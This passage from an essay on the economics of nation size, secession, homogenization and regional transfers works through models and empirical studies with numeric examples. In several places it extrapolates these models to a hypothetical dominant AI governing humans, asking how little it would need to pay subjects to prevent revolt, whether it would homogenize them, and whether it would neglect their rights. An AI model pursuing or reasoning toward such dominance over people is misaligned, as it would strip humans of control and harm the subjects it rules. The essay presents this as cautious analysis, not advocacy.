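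Friedman's assassin is a more difficult case because the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of discontented people. One person who gets close enough can kill a ruler, so reducing the discontented from a thousand to ten may not make the ruler much safer. If harm requires an organized region or an army, scattered individuals pose little threat. Both assumptions are plausible for some rulers. Each version of the model assumes one of them, so neither can be used to determine which applies.

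### Rulers who change their subjects

So far, the ruler has had to take people's differences as they are. Alesina and Reich (2013), in *Nation Building*, let the government reduce them. Each person's utility becomes:

g(1 − (1 − λ) × a × distance) + income − tax

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of homogenization, from 0 to 1. A λ of 0.4 reduces a loss of 10 to 6. The methods Alesina and Reich have in mind include roads to the capital and lessons in a common language, which make a distant government easier to use without changing what people want from it, and indoctrination, which changes their preferences.

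The marginal cost of homogenization starts at zero and rises without limit as λ approaches 1, so nobody makes a population completely alike. One advantage over compensation is that the results can last. A common language may survive indefinitely once people have learned it, whereas a region that stays because of a tax cut expects the cut every year.

In a democracy, people far from the government want more homogenization than people close to it, because they benefit more and everybody shares the cost. The person at the median distance decides. To simplify the mathematics, Alesina and Reich allow only one country or two equal halves. If ga is 8 and the marginal cost of homogenization per person is 2λ/(1 − λ), a made-up function with the right shape, then the median distance in a single country is 0.25, and the median person gains 8 × 0.25 = 2 per unit of λ and votes for λ = 1/2. In each half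 of a divided country, the median distance is 0.125, and the median person votes for only λ = 1/3.

Homogenization can also keep the country together. In this example, a majority would split the country whenever the fixed cost k is below 2 without homogenization, but only when k is below about 0.95 with it. If k is 1.5, for instance, the population chooses to build roads and schools and remain one country instead of separating.

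In Alesina and Reich's model, a secure dictator is a person on the line who sets the policy to suit himself. Making other people more like him would cost money and bring him nothing, so he chooses λ = 0. The ruler in Alesina and Spolaore's model, by contrast, needs some support and can charge higher taxes if that support becomes cheaper to secure. If such a ruler governs the whole line and faces the costs just given, the most profitable λ is about 0.17 at δ = 0.1, 0.5 at δ = 0.5, and 0.67 at δ = 1. In both models, a ruler who can ignore people has little reason to change them. Spolaore's example is the Ottoman government, which could tolerate very different minorities in its empire.

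A threatened dictator has other incentives. In Alesina and Reich's model, he rules for one period, and then a democratic movement overthrows him with probability p. If overthrown, he lives as an ordinary citizen under a policy that others choose, perhaps in a smaller country with higher taxes. Homogenizing the population beforehand brings the future majority's preferences closer to his own, and enough of it stops voters from splitting the country. As p rises, he homogenizes more or the same amount.

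How much a dictator does depends on his position on the line. A dictator from a small minority at one end would lose the most under democracy, so he does more than a democracy would. A dictator whose preferences match those of a successor state's government may do nothing even if he expects to fall, because he will get a policy he likes anyway.

Dictators also choose different methods. Alesina and Reich call homogenization "odious" when the burden falls most heavily on the people furthest from the government, as when a state bans a minority's language. Even if the total burden is the same, a dictator always prefers this method because other people bear it. A majority of voters either prefers to share the burden equally or is indifferent. Secure dictators homogenize less than democracies, but dictators who face a high enough risk of overthrow homogenize as much or more. Alesina and Reich interpret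 the school and language campaigns of nineteenth-century Europe as a response to that risk. A democracy may therefore be as large as it is because an earlier dictator made its people alike enough to stay together.

These results treat the risk of overthrow as fixed, but homogenization may change it. If people revolt because they dislike the government's policy, making them more like the ruler reduces the danger, so the ruler homogenizes more. But people who share a language and similar goals can organize a revolt more easily. A ruler who fears this homogenizes less, which Alesina and Reich compare to the principle of "divide and rule". If the ruler also collects a surplus while in office, the ruler has more to lose, so whichever effect applies becomes stronger. The model does not show which effect is larger in practice.

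A colonizer who loses power goes home and never has to live under the next government, so he does not care whether the country splits or what policy it adopts. If he also cannot influence the chance of losing power, he does not homogenize the population at all, however likely his overthrow is. A threatened dictator's motive to homogenize therefore depends on being affected by what happens after he loses power, and a dominant AI might or might not be. If a sense of national unity would strengthen an independence movement, the colonizer has a reason to prevent it. Alesina and Reich suggest, without modeling it, that he might then practice "negative nation building" and play one ethnic group against another.

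## Secession and the concessions that prevent it

A government can pay discontented people to stay instead of trying to make its population more alike. Economists have worked out how large these payments need to be and who should make them. The payments work well in theory, but governments seldom use them.

### Paying North and South to stay

In the union of North, Center and South, with a fixed cost F of 9 per head and a loss h of 7.5, North and South vote to leave although the three regions are better off together. Spolaore shows how a preference-based transfer rescues this union. Each person in the Center pays an extra tax of 2h/3, which is 5 here, and each person in North and South receives h/3, or 2.5:

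| Person in | Tax saved by union | Loss from the policy | Transfer | Net gain from union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 6 | 0 | −5 | +1 |
| North or South | 6 | −7.5 | +2.5 | +1 |

Everyone gains 1, so all three regions vote to stay. If h were 10, the Center would pay 6.67, and North and South would receive 3.33 each. Everyone would then lose 0.67 by staying, so all three regions would vote to break up, which is the efficient choice. With this transfer, voters keep the union exactly when doing so is efficient.

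The payment doesn't have to be so precise. North and South need only 1.5 per head to do as well as they would alone, so the Center can pay anything from 3 to 6 without giving anyone a reason to secede. But if people in the Center have less than 3 left after tax, they can't afford a transfer that would prevent secession.

### When leaving means fighting

Most regions cannot simply vote themselves out. Spolaore therefore adds a version where North and South arm themselves against the Center, and their chance of winning equals their share of all the arms. Each side buys arms until a little more spending is no longer worth the better odds. The chance of a breakup is then:

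(h/F − 2/3)/(h/F − 1/3)

With F = 9, this is one third at h = 7.5 and one half at h = 9. When h/F is 2/3 or less, North and South have no reason to fight.

Each side's odds of winning depend on how much it has at stake. If we count one person from each region, at h = 7.5 the two rebels would gain 1.5 each from independence, 3 in total, while the person in the Center would lose 6. With twice as much at stake, the Center buys twice as many arms, so the rebels win one time in three. At h = 9, the rebels' combined stake rises to 6 and the odds are even.

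The arms are pure waste. At h = 7.5, the three people spend 2 on them and run a one-in-three risk of losing a union worth 3 more than separation. The expected loss from the war is therefore 3, which equals the whole benefit of the union.

North's people will also accept a smaller payment to stay if they can leave only by war. If they can leave by a vote, they won't stay for less than 1.5 each. Fighting is expensive and usually fails, so a payment of about 0.17 each leaves them as well off as going to war would. Spolaore does not calculate this second payment, but it follows from his formulas. A government that rules out peaceful secession can therefore keep North for a ninth of the money, and the payment approaches zero as the rebels' chance of winning falls. If the same logic applied to a dominant AI whose subjects had no realistic chance of defeating it, it would need to pay them almost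 nothing to prevent revolt, however badly its policies suited them.

F includes the cost of defense, so peace abroad can make secession more likely. If a foreign threat recedes and F falls from 9 to 8, the chance of a breakup at h = 7.5 rises from 33 to 45 percent. Spolaore connects this to the Roman historian Sallust, who thought that fear of an outside enemy had held the Roman Republic together until Rome destroyed Carthage. But a foreign threat also gives the larger region more reason to resist a secession, and in another of Spolaore's models the two sides together may spend more on the conflict over secession as a result.

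### How much compensation is enough

Real countries have more than three regions, and any group of people might consider forming its own state. A government that compensates one group has to tax another, which may then want to leave instead. *The Art of Making Everybody Happy* (Le Breton and Weber, 2003) asks whether any set of taxes can satisfy every possible group. It places people on a line with the government in the middle and lets taxes vary with position. Taxes are "secession-proof" if no group could reduce its combined burden of tax and distance from the government by forming its own state.

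They prove that such taxes exist whenever the union is efficient, provided the population meets two conditions. First, it must be symmetric around the middle. Second, if you slightly extend a group containing everybody from one end of the line up to some point, the group's median must move less than its edge. An evenly spread population meets this second condition, as do some populations that are denser near the ends than in the middle.

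When the population is spread evenly along a line, compensating people for half of what they lose through distance always works. Suppose people at the ends lose 40, people in the middle lose nothing, and the government costs 10 per head. The average loss is then 20, and one state is exactly as good as two.

| Compensation | Tax at the ends | Total burden at the ends | Tax in the middle | Total burden in the middle |
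|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Half | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Full | −10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without compensation, the 40 percent of people closest to one end bear 34 per head in the union but would bear 33 in their own state. With full compensation, the 70 percent closest to the middle bear 30 per head in the union but would bear 28.3 in their own state. Of the three arrangements, only partial compensation leaves no group better off alone.

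The exact rate matters most when the union is barely worth having. If the government costs more than about 10.7 per head, equal taxes also prevent secession, and at 20 or more, any rate between zero and full compensation prevents it. The rule also depends on the line having ends. On an endless line, only full compensation would work, an observation Le Breton and Weber credit to the economist Jacques Drèze.

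Another of their results is that no region can receive more than it pays in, because everybody else would then do better without it. The transfer that saved the three-region union stays within this limit, since North and South pay 3 in tax and get 2.5 back.

If people are spread evenly, and a region leaves only when every one of its residents gains, then an efficient union holds together with equal taxes. Haimanko, Le Breton and Weber (2003), in *Transfers in a Polarized Country*, show that once the population is divided into sufficiently distinct camps, so that polarization passes a critical level, some efficient unions break up unless there are transfers between regions. They measure polarization by the median distance between residents' positions and the country's median position.

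One of their examples has 30 percent of the population at each end of the line and 40 percent in the middle. Give that country 100 people, a government that costs 1,800, and a loss of 50 for everyone at the ends. If one end left, its 30 people would avoid a loss of 1,500 in total, but a second government would cost 1,800, so the union is efficient. Whether it survives depends on the taxes:

| Taxes | Total burden at the ends | Total burden in the middle | Who would leave |
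|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 18 | 68 | 18 | Either end, which would bear 60 alone |
| Ends pay 10, middle pays 30 | 60 | 30 | Nobody |
| Ends receive 2, middle pays 48 | 48 | 48 | The middle, which would bear 45 alone |

If the citizens vote on compensation, they choose the last row, because 60 of the 100 live at the ends and want as much as they can get. The compensation is then so high that the people who pay for it secede. In the evenly spread population that Alesina and Spolaore studied, by contrast, voters rejected compensation altogether. Haimanko and colleagues show that a suitable transfer would still prevent secession in a polarized population, but majority voting does not produce it.

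### Why such payments are rare

Some border regions with their own language or culture get favorable fiscal treatment. Spolaore mentions Italy's special-status regions, northern Sweden, and some provinces of Canada and Argentina. But transfers based purely on preferences seem to be rare, and he gives several reasons why.

Preferences are hard to observe, and people can profit by exaggerating their losses. If North's true loss is 5, its people would stay without payment, but by claiming 7.5 they could collect 2.5 each. A government that suspects every region of exaggerating may refuse them all, including the one that really is about to leave. The government also needs an administration to run the payments and taxes to fund them, and high taxes discourage people from working and saving.

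Even a government that knew everyone's losses would have trouble making a believable promise to keep paying compensation, because taxes are easier to change than borders. Once North has given up its chance to leave, the Center can stop paying, which raises its own gain from 1 to 6 and leaves North 1.5 worse off than it would have been alone. If North expects this, it will reject an offer that would have benefited both sides.

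Eritrea's secession from Ethiopia illustrates the risk North faces. Eritrea joined Ethiopia in 1952 as a federal unit with its own institutions, but by 1962 Ethiopia had ended this power-sharing and made it an ordinary province. A war of about 30 years followed. In 1993 more than 99 percent of Eritrean voters chose independence, which left Ethiopia without a coastline.

An outsider can make a promise more credible. In the 1960s, separatists in the German-speaking province of Bolzano, or South Tyrol, caused serious disturbances in northern Italy, including some acts of terrorism. Italy and Austria then made a treaty in 1971. According to Spolaore, it promised the province more autonomy, including considerable control over its own finances, and allowed the two countries to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Italy could still have broken its promise, but Austria could then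 have taken it to court.

A dominant AI could not rely on outsiders in this way to make its promises credible. By definition no rival could displace it, so there might be no outside state to complain, as Austria did, and no court whose judgment it had to respect. It might find other ways to commit itself, but if the reasoning about human governments applies to it, its power would make its promises harder to believe.

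Preference-based transfers can also seem unfair because they compensate dissatisfaction rather than need. A rich region that dislikes the government may receive money from a poor one that likes it. Spolaore cites research on mergers of Japanese municipalities in which the national government could have raised total welfare by paying richer municipalities to join. Politicians would understandably be reluctant to propose such payments.

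Finally, a transfer has to be renegotiated repeatedly, while independence ends the bargaining. *A Dynamic Theory of Secession* (Esteban, Flamand and colleagues, 2018) models a country where the group in power makes an offer in every period, and the other group accepts it or fights. It finds that more patient groups are more likely to separate. Suppose that independence costs a region 10 once and then brings it 1 a year forever. If its people discount the future at 20 percent a year, that income is worth 5, which is less than the cost, so they stay. At 5 percent it is worth 20, so they leave. But if the group out of power is small enough, the group in power can always keep the peace by sharing some of the surplus.

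### Regions that leave over money

People who agree completely about language and law can still want separate states. In Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland's 1997 model, regions differ only in how income is distributed, and the government only redistributes it. Spolaore divides a region's incentives in this model into three parts. By leaving, the region can set the tax rate that its own median voter wants. It also stops sharing a tax base with the rest of the country, which benefits a rich region and hurts a poor one. And it loses income because the smaller economy is less efficient.

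For example, take two regions of equal population, with average incomes of 120 and 80. The government taxes income at 30 percent and pays everyone an equal share of the revenue. People in the rich region pay 36 on average and receive 30, so they lose 6. If separation would cost each region 4 per head, the rich region gains 2 per head by leaving, even if it is content with the tax rate. The poor region would lose 10 per head by leaving, its subsidy of 6 plus the 4. It would leave only if having its own tax rate were worth more than that to its decisive voter, which is possible but would require strong disagreement over the rate.

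The union can respond by taxing less. At a 20 percent rate, the rich region loses only 4 and no longer gains by leaving, but the poor region receives a smaller subsidy. Le Breton and Weber report that in Bolton and Roland's model, such concessions to the rich make secession less likely but cannot always prevent it.

Ordinary redistribution is therefore a poor substitute for preference-based transfers. It is common and easy to administer because governments can measure income, but the regions that dislike the government's policies are not necessarily poor. Spolaore concludes that, on balance, redistribution tends to make borders less stable. Esteban and colleagues cite a study of 31 federal states by Deiwiks, Cederman and Gleditsch, which found that secessionist conflict occurred in regions with incomes well below or well above the national average, while regions near the average were the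 most peaceful.

The two kinds of difference can also offset each other. In *Divided We Stand*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Vanschoonbeek (2020) argues that people who disagree about what the government should do are less willing to pay for it, so taxes fall and rich regions lose less to redistribution. Suppose disagreement lowers the tax rate in the example above from 30 to 15 percent. The rich region's loss from redistribution falls from 6 to 3, so it stays as long as the disagreement itself makes each of its people worse off by less than 1.

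Vanschoonbeek applies the idea to Belgium, where Flanders was long poorer than Wallonia but overtook it after the Second World War. In his calibrated model, the share of Belgian income taken in taxes would be about 30 percent higher if everyone agreed about policy. He suggests that disagreement may have helped hold the country together by keeping taxes tolerable for wealthy Flemings. His data from many countries support part of the argument, since tax revenue is lower where votes are split among more parties. The claim that lower taxes make borders more stable depends more on the model. If he is right, a more varied population does not always make a state harder to hold together, even when it leaves people less satisfied with what the state does.

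### When autonomy helps

Autonomy is a concession in kind that lets a region run its own schools, courts or taxes. The region loses less from living under a distant government, but the country gives up some economies of scale. Le Breton and Weber cite a 1998 estimate that Iceland's separate language cost the country about 3 percent of its national product. Autonomy is also a bit more credible than a cash payment, because a region with its own parliament and officials can resist if the center tries to take its powers back.

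For the same reason, autonomy can also help a region secede. Some political scientists Spolaore cites argue that federal states have a good record of accommodating ethnic conflict, but others argue that their federal structure made it much easier for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union to break up. The states that seceded in the American Civil War also already had their own governments.

In a model from 2010, Spolaore finds that more autonomy makes a region less likely to secede only if the region already has a lot of it. In a centralized state, a small step toward autonomy can have the opposite effect. The conflict formula can illustrate how this happens. Suppose that autonomy reduces h, but also gives the region police, revenue and officials that make each unit of its arms more effective. With F = 9 and made-up values for both effects:

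| Autonomy | h | Effectiveness of rebels' arms relative to the Center's | Chance of breakup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1 | 33% |
| A little | 7 | 2 | 40% |
| More | 6.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Extensive | 6 | 3 | 0% |

A little autonomy doubles a region's ability to act on its grievance but leaves most of the grievance in place, so a government that makes concessions reluctantly and in small steps may strengthen a region that still has a reason to fight. Extensive autonomy removes that reason, so the region's strength no longer matters.

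The amount of autonomy needed to prevent secession depends on how far force decides borders. Spolaore finds that decentralization is more likely to stabilize a state where laws and norms prevent the use of force over borders. If no group of subjects could defeat a dominant AI by force, the AI might also be able to let them govern themselves without worrying that they would use their new institutions to break away. This inference extends a model of human regions to an AI, and it assumes that the AI's hold on power is secure against any such group.

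Voters in at least some places seem to treat autonomy as a substitute for independence. In a 2006 poll, 52 percent of Scots supported independence, but support tended to fall to between 20 and 30 percent when polls also offered greater devolution. In 2014, Scotland voted to remain in the United Kingdom. Quebec came closer to leaving Canada in 1995, when 49.4 percent voted for independence.

In East Timor, an offer of autonomy failed to prevent secession. Indonesia invaded the territory in 1975, and in August 1999 it let the people there vote on a plan for wide autonomy within Indonesia. Despite intimidation by militias, 78.5 percent rejected the plan, which meant choosing independence. After more than two decades of occupation, Indonesia would have struggled to offer any form of autonomy that the East Timorese trusted.

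In Vanschoonbeek's calibrated model, Belgium's change to a federal state, which gave Flanders more autonomy, reduced the number of Flemish voters who would gain from independence. But it also led to higher taxes, because people are more willing to pay taxes to a government close to them, and this gave the wealthiest Flemings more to gain from leaving.

### Two tests against real breakups

Most of this theory uses made-up numbers on imaginary lines. In *The stability and breakup of nations*, Desmet, Le Breton and colleagues (2011) tried to use real numbers. In their model, people vote on taxes that pay for public goods, and they benefit less from those goods the more they differ culturally from their fellow citizens. A parameter sets how much these differences matter.

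To find a plausible range for the weight on culture, they used the map of Europe. The Basque Country, Scotland or Sardinia would leave its state with the consent of the rest if the weight were too high, and some pair among 22 European countries would merge if it were too low. The range in between is consistent with the borders around 2000. As the weight rose, the Basque Country was the first to leave, followed by Scotland. That ranking sounds right, but it is a weak test because the data had only three candidates and did not include Catalonia or Flanders.

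Yugoslavia was a better test because it had played no part in setting the range. Desmet and colleagues calculated how much each of five republics would gain by leaving the rest, let the one with the most to gain go first, and then repeated the calculation for those that remained. They assumed that Serbia, the dominant republic, would never leave. The table gives the gain for the median person as a share of income:

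| Republic | Low weight on culture, whole country intact | High weight on culture, whole country intact | High weight on culture, when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | −1.2% | +8.5% | +8.5% |
| Slovenia | +2.0% | +6.3% | +7.9% |
| Bosnia | −24.2% | +1.3% | +11.7% |
| Macedonia | −32.6% | −5.6% | +10.0% |
| Montenegro | −46.3% | −24.4% | −9.6% |

With a low weight on culture, the model predicts that Slovenia leaves first. Croatia, which had preferred to stay, then gains 1.1 percent by following it, and the rest remain together. With a high weight, only Montenegro stays with Serbia. Macedonia prefers to stay at first but would gain by leaving once Croatia and Slovenia have gone, because each departure makes the next more attractive. In reality, Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on the same day in June 1991, Macedonia followed in September, and Bosnia in April 1992. Montenegro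 stayed with Serbia until 2006. The prediction was close, apart from the order of Bosnia and Macedonia.

In Desmet and colleagues' model of Yugoslavia, cultural differences explain the breakup, since no republic wanted to leave once those differences were removed. The order of departure hardly changed when they made every pair of republics equally different in culture, so economic differences explain that order. Slovenia, the first to leave in the model, had an income per person more than two and a half times the Yugoslav average.

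The model's result for Yugoslavia is uncertain, partly because it uses income figures averaged over 1984 and 2004. The 2004 values came after the wars, so they partly reflect the breakup they are meant to explain. With the 1984 figures and a low weight on culture, Yugoslavia stays together in the model. The model also treats each republic as culturally uniform, although Serb minorities inside Croatia and Bosnia were central to the wars there.

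The most contentious choice is to measure culture by the genetic distance between populations. Desmet and colleagues treat this distance as a record of how much two populations have mixed, and assume that populations that mixed more also share more of their culture. They don't claim that genes determine what people want from government. They also raise the obvious objection that ideas can spread without intermarriage. Danes and Germans might have mixed little for 30 generations and still have come to think alike through books, schools and religion.

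In a check of the genetic measure, genetic distances among 14 European countries had a correlation of 0.56 with differences in their answers to 430 survey questions about life, family, religion and morals. Controlling for geography and language reduced the correlation to 0.28, but it remained statistically significant, whereas the correlations for geography and language did not when tested in the same way. Genetic distance is therefore a usable but rough proxy for these differences within Europe. The data for Yugoslavia were thinner, averaging 12 genes per comparison and only three for comparisons involving Montenegro. Setting the distances between all republics equal gives similar results, so the exact values may not matter much, but their general size does.

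Desmet and colleagues used the same model to compare all 678,570 ways of grouping 11 members of the European Union into countries. Total welfare was highest either when every country stayed independent or when all 11 merged into one, depending on the weight given to culture. Merging all 11 was best for most of the weights consistent with Europe's actual borders. So even when no two countries want to merge, their people may on the whole be better off under one government, though some of them could suffer large losses.

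*Adjusting the Size of Nations* (Suesse 2019) tests the theory against data on separatist protests in 183 provinces of the Soviet Union between 1987 and 1992. Provinces that differed more from the center had more protests per head, and proposals for autonomy drew disproportionate support in large provinces, which could spread the cost of their own government over more people. Both patterns persisted after Suesse accounted for repression and other influences on turnout. Protest is a better sign of discontent than census categories, but it still depends on who can organize.

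An earlier version of the study, *Accounting for the Size of Nations*, used 184 provinces and also looked at local leaders. The conditions that made the public want secession were only weakly related to whether the leaders pursued it. Models in which a region leaves as soon as its people would gain from it leave out the leaders' decision. A ruler might therefore keep a discontented province by satisfying a few officials, which would cost far less than compensating all its residents.

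## Statistical evidence on size, diversity and the cost of government

The breakups of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union helped prompt economists to study borders, so those two cases may make the theory look stronger than it is. A broader test compares all countries, including those that show no sign of breaking up, to see whether government costs more where there are more people. Economists have mostly used data on government spending for this, and after two decades of work they still disagreed about whether a larger population raises or lowers spending.

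### Government spending and population

Alesina and Wacziarg (1998), in *Openness, Country Size and Government*, found that public consumption is a larger share of national output in smaller countries. Public consumption is what a government spends on running its services, such as the pay of judges, soldiers and teachers, but not pensions or other cash benefits. One would expect this result if small populations have to pay much the same fixed costs as large ones.

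The effect is fairly small. In *Population size and the size of government*, Krieger and Meierrieks (2019) applied the usual method to 130 countries between 1970 and 2014. When they pooled all countries and years, a doubling of population went with a fall of about 4 percent in the government's share of output. For a country with a typical share, that means a fall from about 17 percent of output to a little over 16. If economies of scale were the only reason, fixed costs would make up only about 8 percent of public consumption, because doubling the population halves the fixed cost per person and leaves other costs per person unchanged.

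Krieger and Meierrieks mention two other possible reasons, neither of which involves splitting the cost of a court among more taxpayers. A populous country is harder to attack, so it can spend less on defense. Its large home market also makes it less dependent on trade, so its government has less need to protect people against economic shocks from abroad.

In his Independent Institute review, Friedman objects to the measure itself because spending depends on how much of a public good people buy as well as on its price. Suppose a unit of policing costs 10 dollars per head in a small country and 5 in a large one. The small country buys 4 units and spends 40 dollars per head. The large country spends 20 if it also buys 4 units, but the lower price may lead it to buy 8 units and spend 40, or 10 units and spend 50. Policing is half as expensive in the large country in all three cases. Economies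 of scale lower spending only if people don't buy much more when the price falls, and Friedman notes that Alesina and Spolaore give no reason to expect this.

The results for individual spending categories also don't match where economies of scale would be expected. They are plausible for defense, but Alesina and Spolaore found no statistically significant saving on it in larger countries. They did find one on schooling. Friedman expected none there, because most of the cost is per school and even a small country has many schools. Alliances could explain the defense result. Spolaore observes that some large states, such as the United States, defend smaller ones, which can then spend less.

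Friedman suggests that people in a homogeneous country agree about what schools should teach and how, so schooling of a given quality costs less and they buy more of it. If people in larger countries disagree more, they may spend less on schools because they get less for their money. Their low spending would then be a sign of a heterogeneity cost to the subjects, although it looks like efficiency.

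### The same country with more people

Small and large countries differ in many ways besides population, so later researchers compared each country with itself in other years. This removes lasting differences such as climate or colonial history. In *Openness, country size, and government size* (2009), Ram used 41 years of data for more than 150 countries. Pooling the data gave the familiar result that larger countries have smaller governments, but he found little evidence for it when he compared each country only with itself. In *Reply to "A Replication Study of 'Openness, Country Size, and Government Size'"* (2019), he reports that Andrew Musau reproduced his estimates almost exactly and could not find a significant negative link either.

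The choice of data matters a lot. Krieger and Meierrieks made the same kind of comparison with a later edition of the international dataset that Ram had used, and found that a doubling of population went with a fall of 16 to 24 percent in the government's share of output.

However, Krieger and Meierrieks don't trust this figure. Population and government spending both drift over the decades, and two drifting series can appear closely related when neither affects the other. When they looked at year-to-year changes, which don't drift this way, the link was no longer statistically significant.

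Yearly changes reveal little about the long run, so they also used a model that estimates a separate long-run relationship for each country, allowing for events that affect many countries at once, and averages the results. In this model the sign reverses, and a larger population goes with a larger government share. They conclude that the costs of congestion, crime, conflict and disagreement outweigh the savings from scale. Disagreement can raise spending, for example, because more populous countries have more interest groups and parties, and a winning coalition may have to pay for more of their pet projects.

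The estimated effect is so large that it is hard to believe, which weakens this as evidence that larger populations cost more to govern. The lowest of the main estimates implies that doubling the population multiplies the government's share of output by 4.6, which would raise a typical government's share from 17 percent to about 80 percent. The highest implies a factor of almost 14, which would put the share above 100 percent of output. The model removes worldwide trends, so perhaps the estimates should be applied only to population growth beyond what other countries experience. Even then, 10 percent more people would increase the government's share by 23 to 43 percent.

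Each country's estimate uses only 41 yearly observations, and a few extreme estimates can greatly change the average across 130 countries. When Krieger and Meierrieks required the effect to be the same in every country, the long-run coefficient was negative. They prefer the model with separate effects because it fits the data more closely, but more flexible models usually fit more closely. One can safely conclude from their work only that the earlier evidence for cheaper government in larger countries is weaker than it looked.

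They also split the sample by population and found a positive long-run effect in countries with more than 10 million people, but no significant effect in smaller ones. They suggest that the costs of size might appear only above some threshold. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Comparing a country with itself over time also reveals little about what happens when a state takes in a region with different preferences. Most countries in these years grew because births exceeded deaths, and the children mostly resembled the people already there. As in the earlier example of languages A and B, such growth leaves the average loss unchanged, though the data can still show the effects of crowding. The population governed by a dominant AI would probably grow in the same way, so in this one respect the data resemble its situation better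 than a history of conquest would. This inference rests on countries that were all far smaller than the world and had rivals.

### Services, institutions and diversity

Results for local government are somewhat more favorable to economies of scale. Krieger and Meierrieks cite a study by Andrews and Boyne, who found that larger local governments in England had lower administrative costs. In *Population and Politics* (2020), Gerring and Veenendaal find that more populous countries have markedly smaller governments, but that the pattern is either weaker or absent among smaller units within countries. They do not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a town does not need its own army or currency, so it avoids some of the fixed costs that a small country has to pay.

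What people get for their taxes does not seem to depend much on population either. *Population and Politics* reports inconsistent findings about size and public services, and no relationship between size and social inequality or long-term growth. In *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, Rose (2006) used data on 200 countries over forty years to look for effects of population size on income, inflation, health, education, the quality of institutions and the heterogeneity of the population, among other things. Small countries traded more, but he found no other systematic difference.

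If Rose is right about heterogeneity, large countries are no more diverse than small ones, and the economic argument seems to fail at its first step. Gerring and Veenendaal disagree with him. In *Cohesion*, another chapter of their book, they compare population with various measures of ethnic and linguistic diversity and find a strong relationship. The results may differ because the studies used different measures of diversity. But even if Rose is right, his result would not refute the theory, because people may have drawn borders with diversity in mind.

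### When borders adjust to diversity

Comparing existing states can hide the cost of a larger state, as with Spolaore's small houses in cold climates. A made-up example shows how misleading this can be.

Suppose that a government has a fixed cost of 100 million dollars, and that for every million people in the country, the average person loses another 4 dollars because policy fits less well. In a country of n million people, each person then pays 100/n in tax and loses 4n through disagreement. The sum is smallest at 5 million people, where each part is 20 dollars. The table compares this country, in the highlands, with two others that also have the best size for their circumstances:

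| Place | Fixed cost | Loss per person for each million people | Best population | Average loss at that size | Average loss if population doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | $100 million | $4 | 5 million | $20 | $40 |
| Plains | $100 million | $1 | 10 million | $10 | $20 |
| Plains with dangerous neighbors | $400 million | $1 | 20 million | $20 | $40 |

In all three countries, doubling the population by adding people who are increasingly different would double the average loss. Yet the plains country has twice as many people as the highland country and half the average loss, while the country with dangerous neighbors has four times as many people as the highland country and the same average loss. A researcher who saw only these populations and losses would find no clear relationship and might wrongly conclude that size does not matter.

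Turchin and colleagues, cited in Spolaore's 2022 survey, argue that conflict between nomads from the Eurasian steppe and settled farmers historically favored large states, because the farmers had to invest in defense and in a government able to organize it.

Borders also depend on things unrelated to preferences. To explain why Europe ended up with many states while China stayed under one government, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues simulated wars over land in which fertile areas were more tempting to conquer. In their simulations, either terrain or farmland productivity alone was enough to produce the difference. If they are right, one can't infer from Europe's many small states that Europeans disagreed more about how to be governed.

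Institutions adjust, as borders do. In *Concentration*, a chapter of *Population and Politics*, Gerring and Veenendaal argue that larger populations tend to have governments in which power is more divided, partly because a varied population is hard to govern from one place. A large federation may therefore have few discontented people because it already lets its regions make many of their own laws. Its experience is evidence about policy tailored to each region, so it would be a poor guide to what the same people would suffer, or do, under one policy for everyone.

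### Borders drawn by outsiders

Economists can reduce this problem by studying countries whose inhabitants did not choose the borders. *Country size and the rule of law* (Olsson and Hansson, 2011) found that countries with larger territories have a weaker rule of law, measured by how well the legal system protects people against arbitrary government and the seizure of their property. An earlier version of the study, in Hansson's thesis, *Essays on Social Distance, Institutions, and Economic Growth*, focuses on 127 former colonies whose borders have not changed since the colonial powers set them.

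Olsson and Hansson give two reasons for the pattern. The first is that courts and police tend to be weaker farther from the capital. Consistent with this, they found that among countries of the same size, the rule of law was weaker where the capital was far from the country's center. The second is that a large territory usually contains more valuable land and minerals. A ruler who lives off these depends less on trade and has less interest in protecting private property.

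Neither reason requires people to disagree. Olsson and Hansson also measure territory, which is a poor substitute for population. Bangladesh, for example, has far more people than Mongolia on much less land. The relationship persisted when they accounted for ethnic fractionalization, so ethnic diversity as economists usually measure it does not explain the result. They found a cost of governing distant places, and it falls on the subjects, while a ruler with plenty of mines may be better off with a large, badly policed country than with a small, well-run one.

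Distance from a capital might matter little to a dominant AI if it could run every local court directly. But if the AI drew its income from land and machines, it would have the same motive as the mine-owning ruler to neglect its subjects' rights. Both points are extrapolated from a finding about human states.

In a 2011 study that Spolaore summarizes, Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski tried to measure how artificial states are. They call a state artificial if its borders do not match the division of nationalities that its people want. One measure is how much a country's borders split ethnic groups between it and its neighbors. The other is how straight its land borders are, because a straight border is more likely to have been chosen by someone drawing on a map. Both measures are correlated with several indicators of political and economic success, and Spolaore considers the evidence consistent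 with substantial heterogeneity costs. However, straight borders often run through deserts, so some of the correlation may reflect poor land.

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou studied ethnic groups split by the borders that European powers drew during the "scramble for Africa". According to Spolaore, they found that these groups have suffered significantly longer and more devastating civil wars. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries, because the groups had no part in drawing the borders that divided them.

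It is still unclear how division affected these groups. A group that would have been large in one state may be a small minority in two, living in both under laws that other people chose, which would be a heterogeneity cost. But a divided group also has relatives across the border who can shelter and arm its fighters, much as India helped the Bengalis in 1971. The border would then make rebellion easier without making anyone's grievance worse. The finding is evidence that borders were badly placed rather than that large states are the problem, because a state large enough to contain the whole group would not have divided it.

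### What fractionalization measures

Much of the other research on diversity relies on fractionalization, which is one minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. A country where 90 percent speak language A and 10 percent speak B has a fractionalization of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.18. Hansson's thesis cites studies that link diversity to distorted government policies, corruption, slower growth and worse provision of public goods.

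The index is easy to calculate from a census, but it contains no information about whom the government suits. In the table below, the government works only in language A:

| Population | Fractionalization | Share whom the policy fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% speak A, 10% speak B | 0.18 | 10% |
| 10% speak A, 90% speak B | 0.18 | 90% |
| 50% speak A, 50% speak B | 0.50 | 50% |
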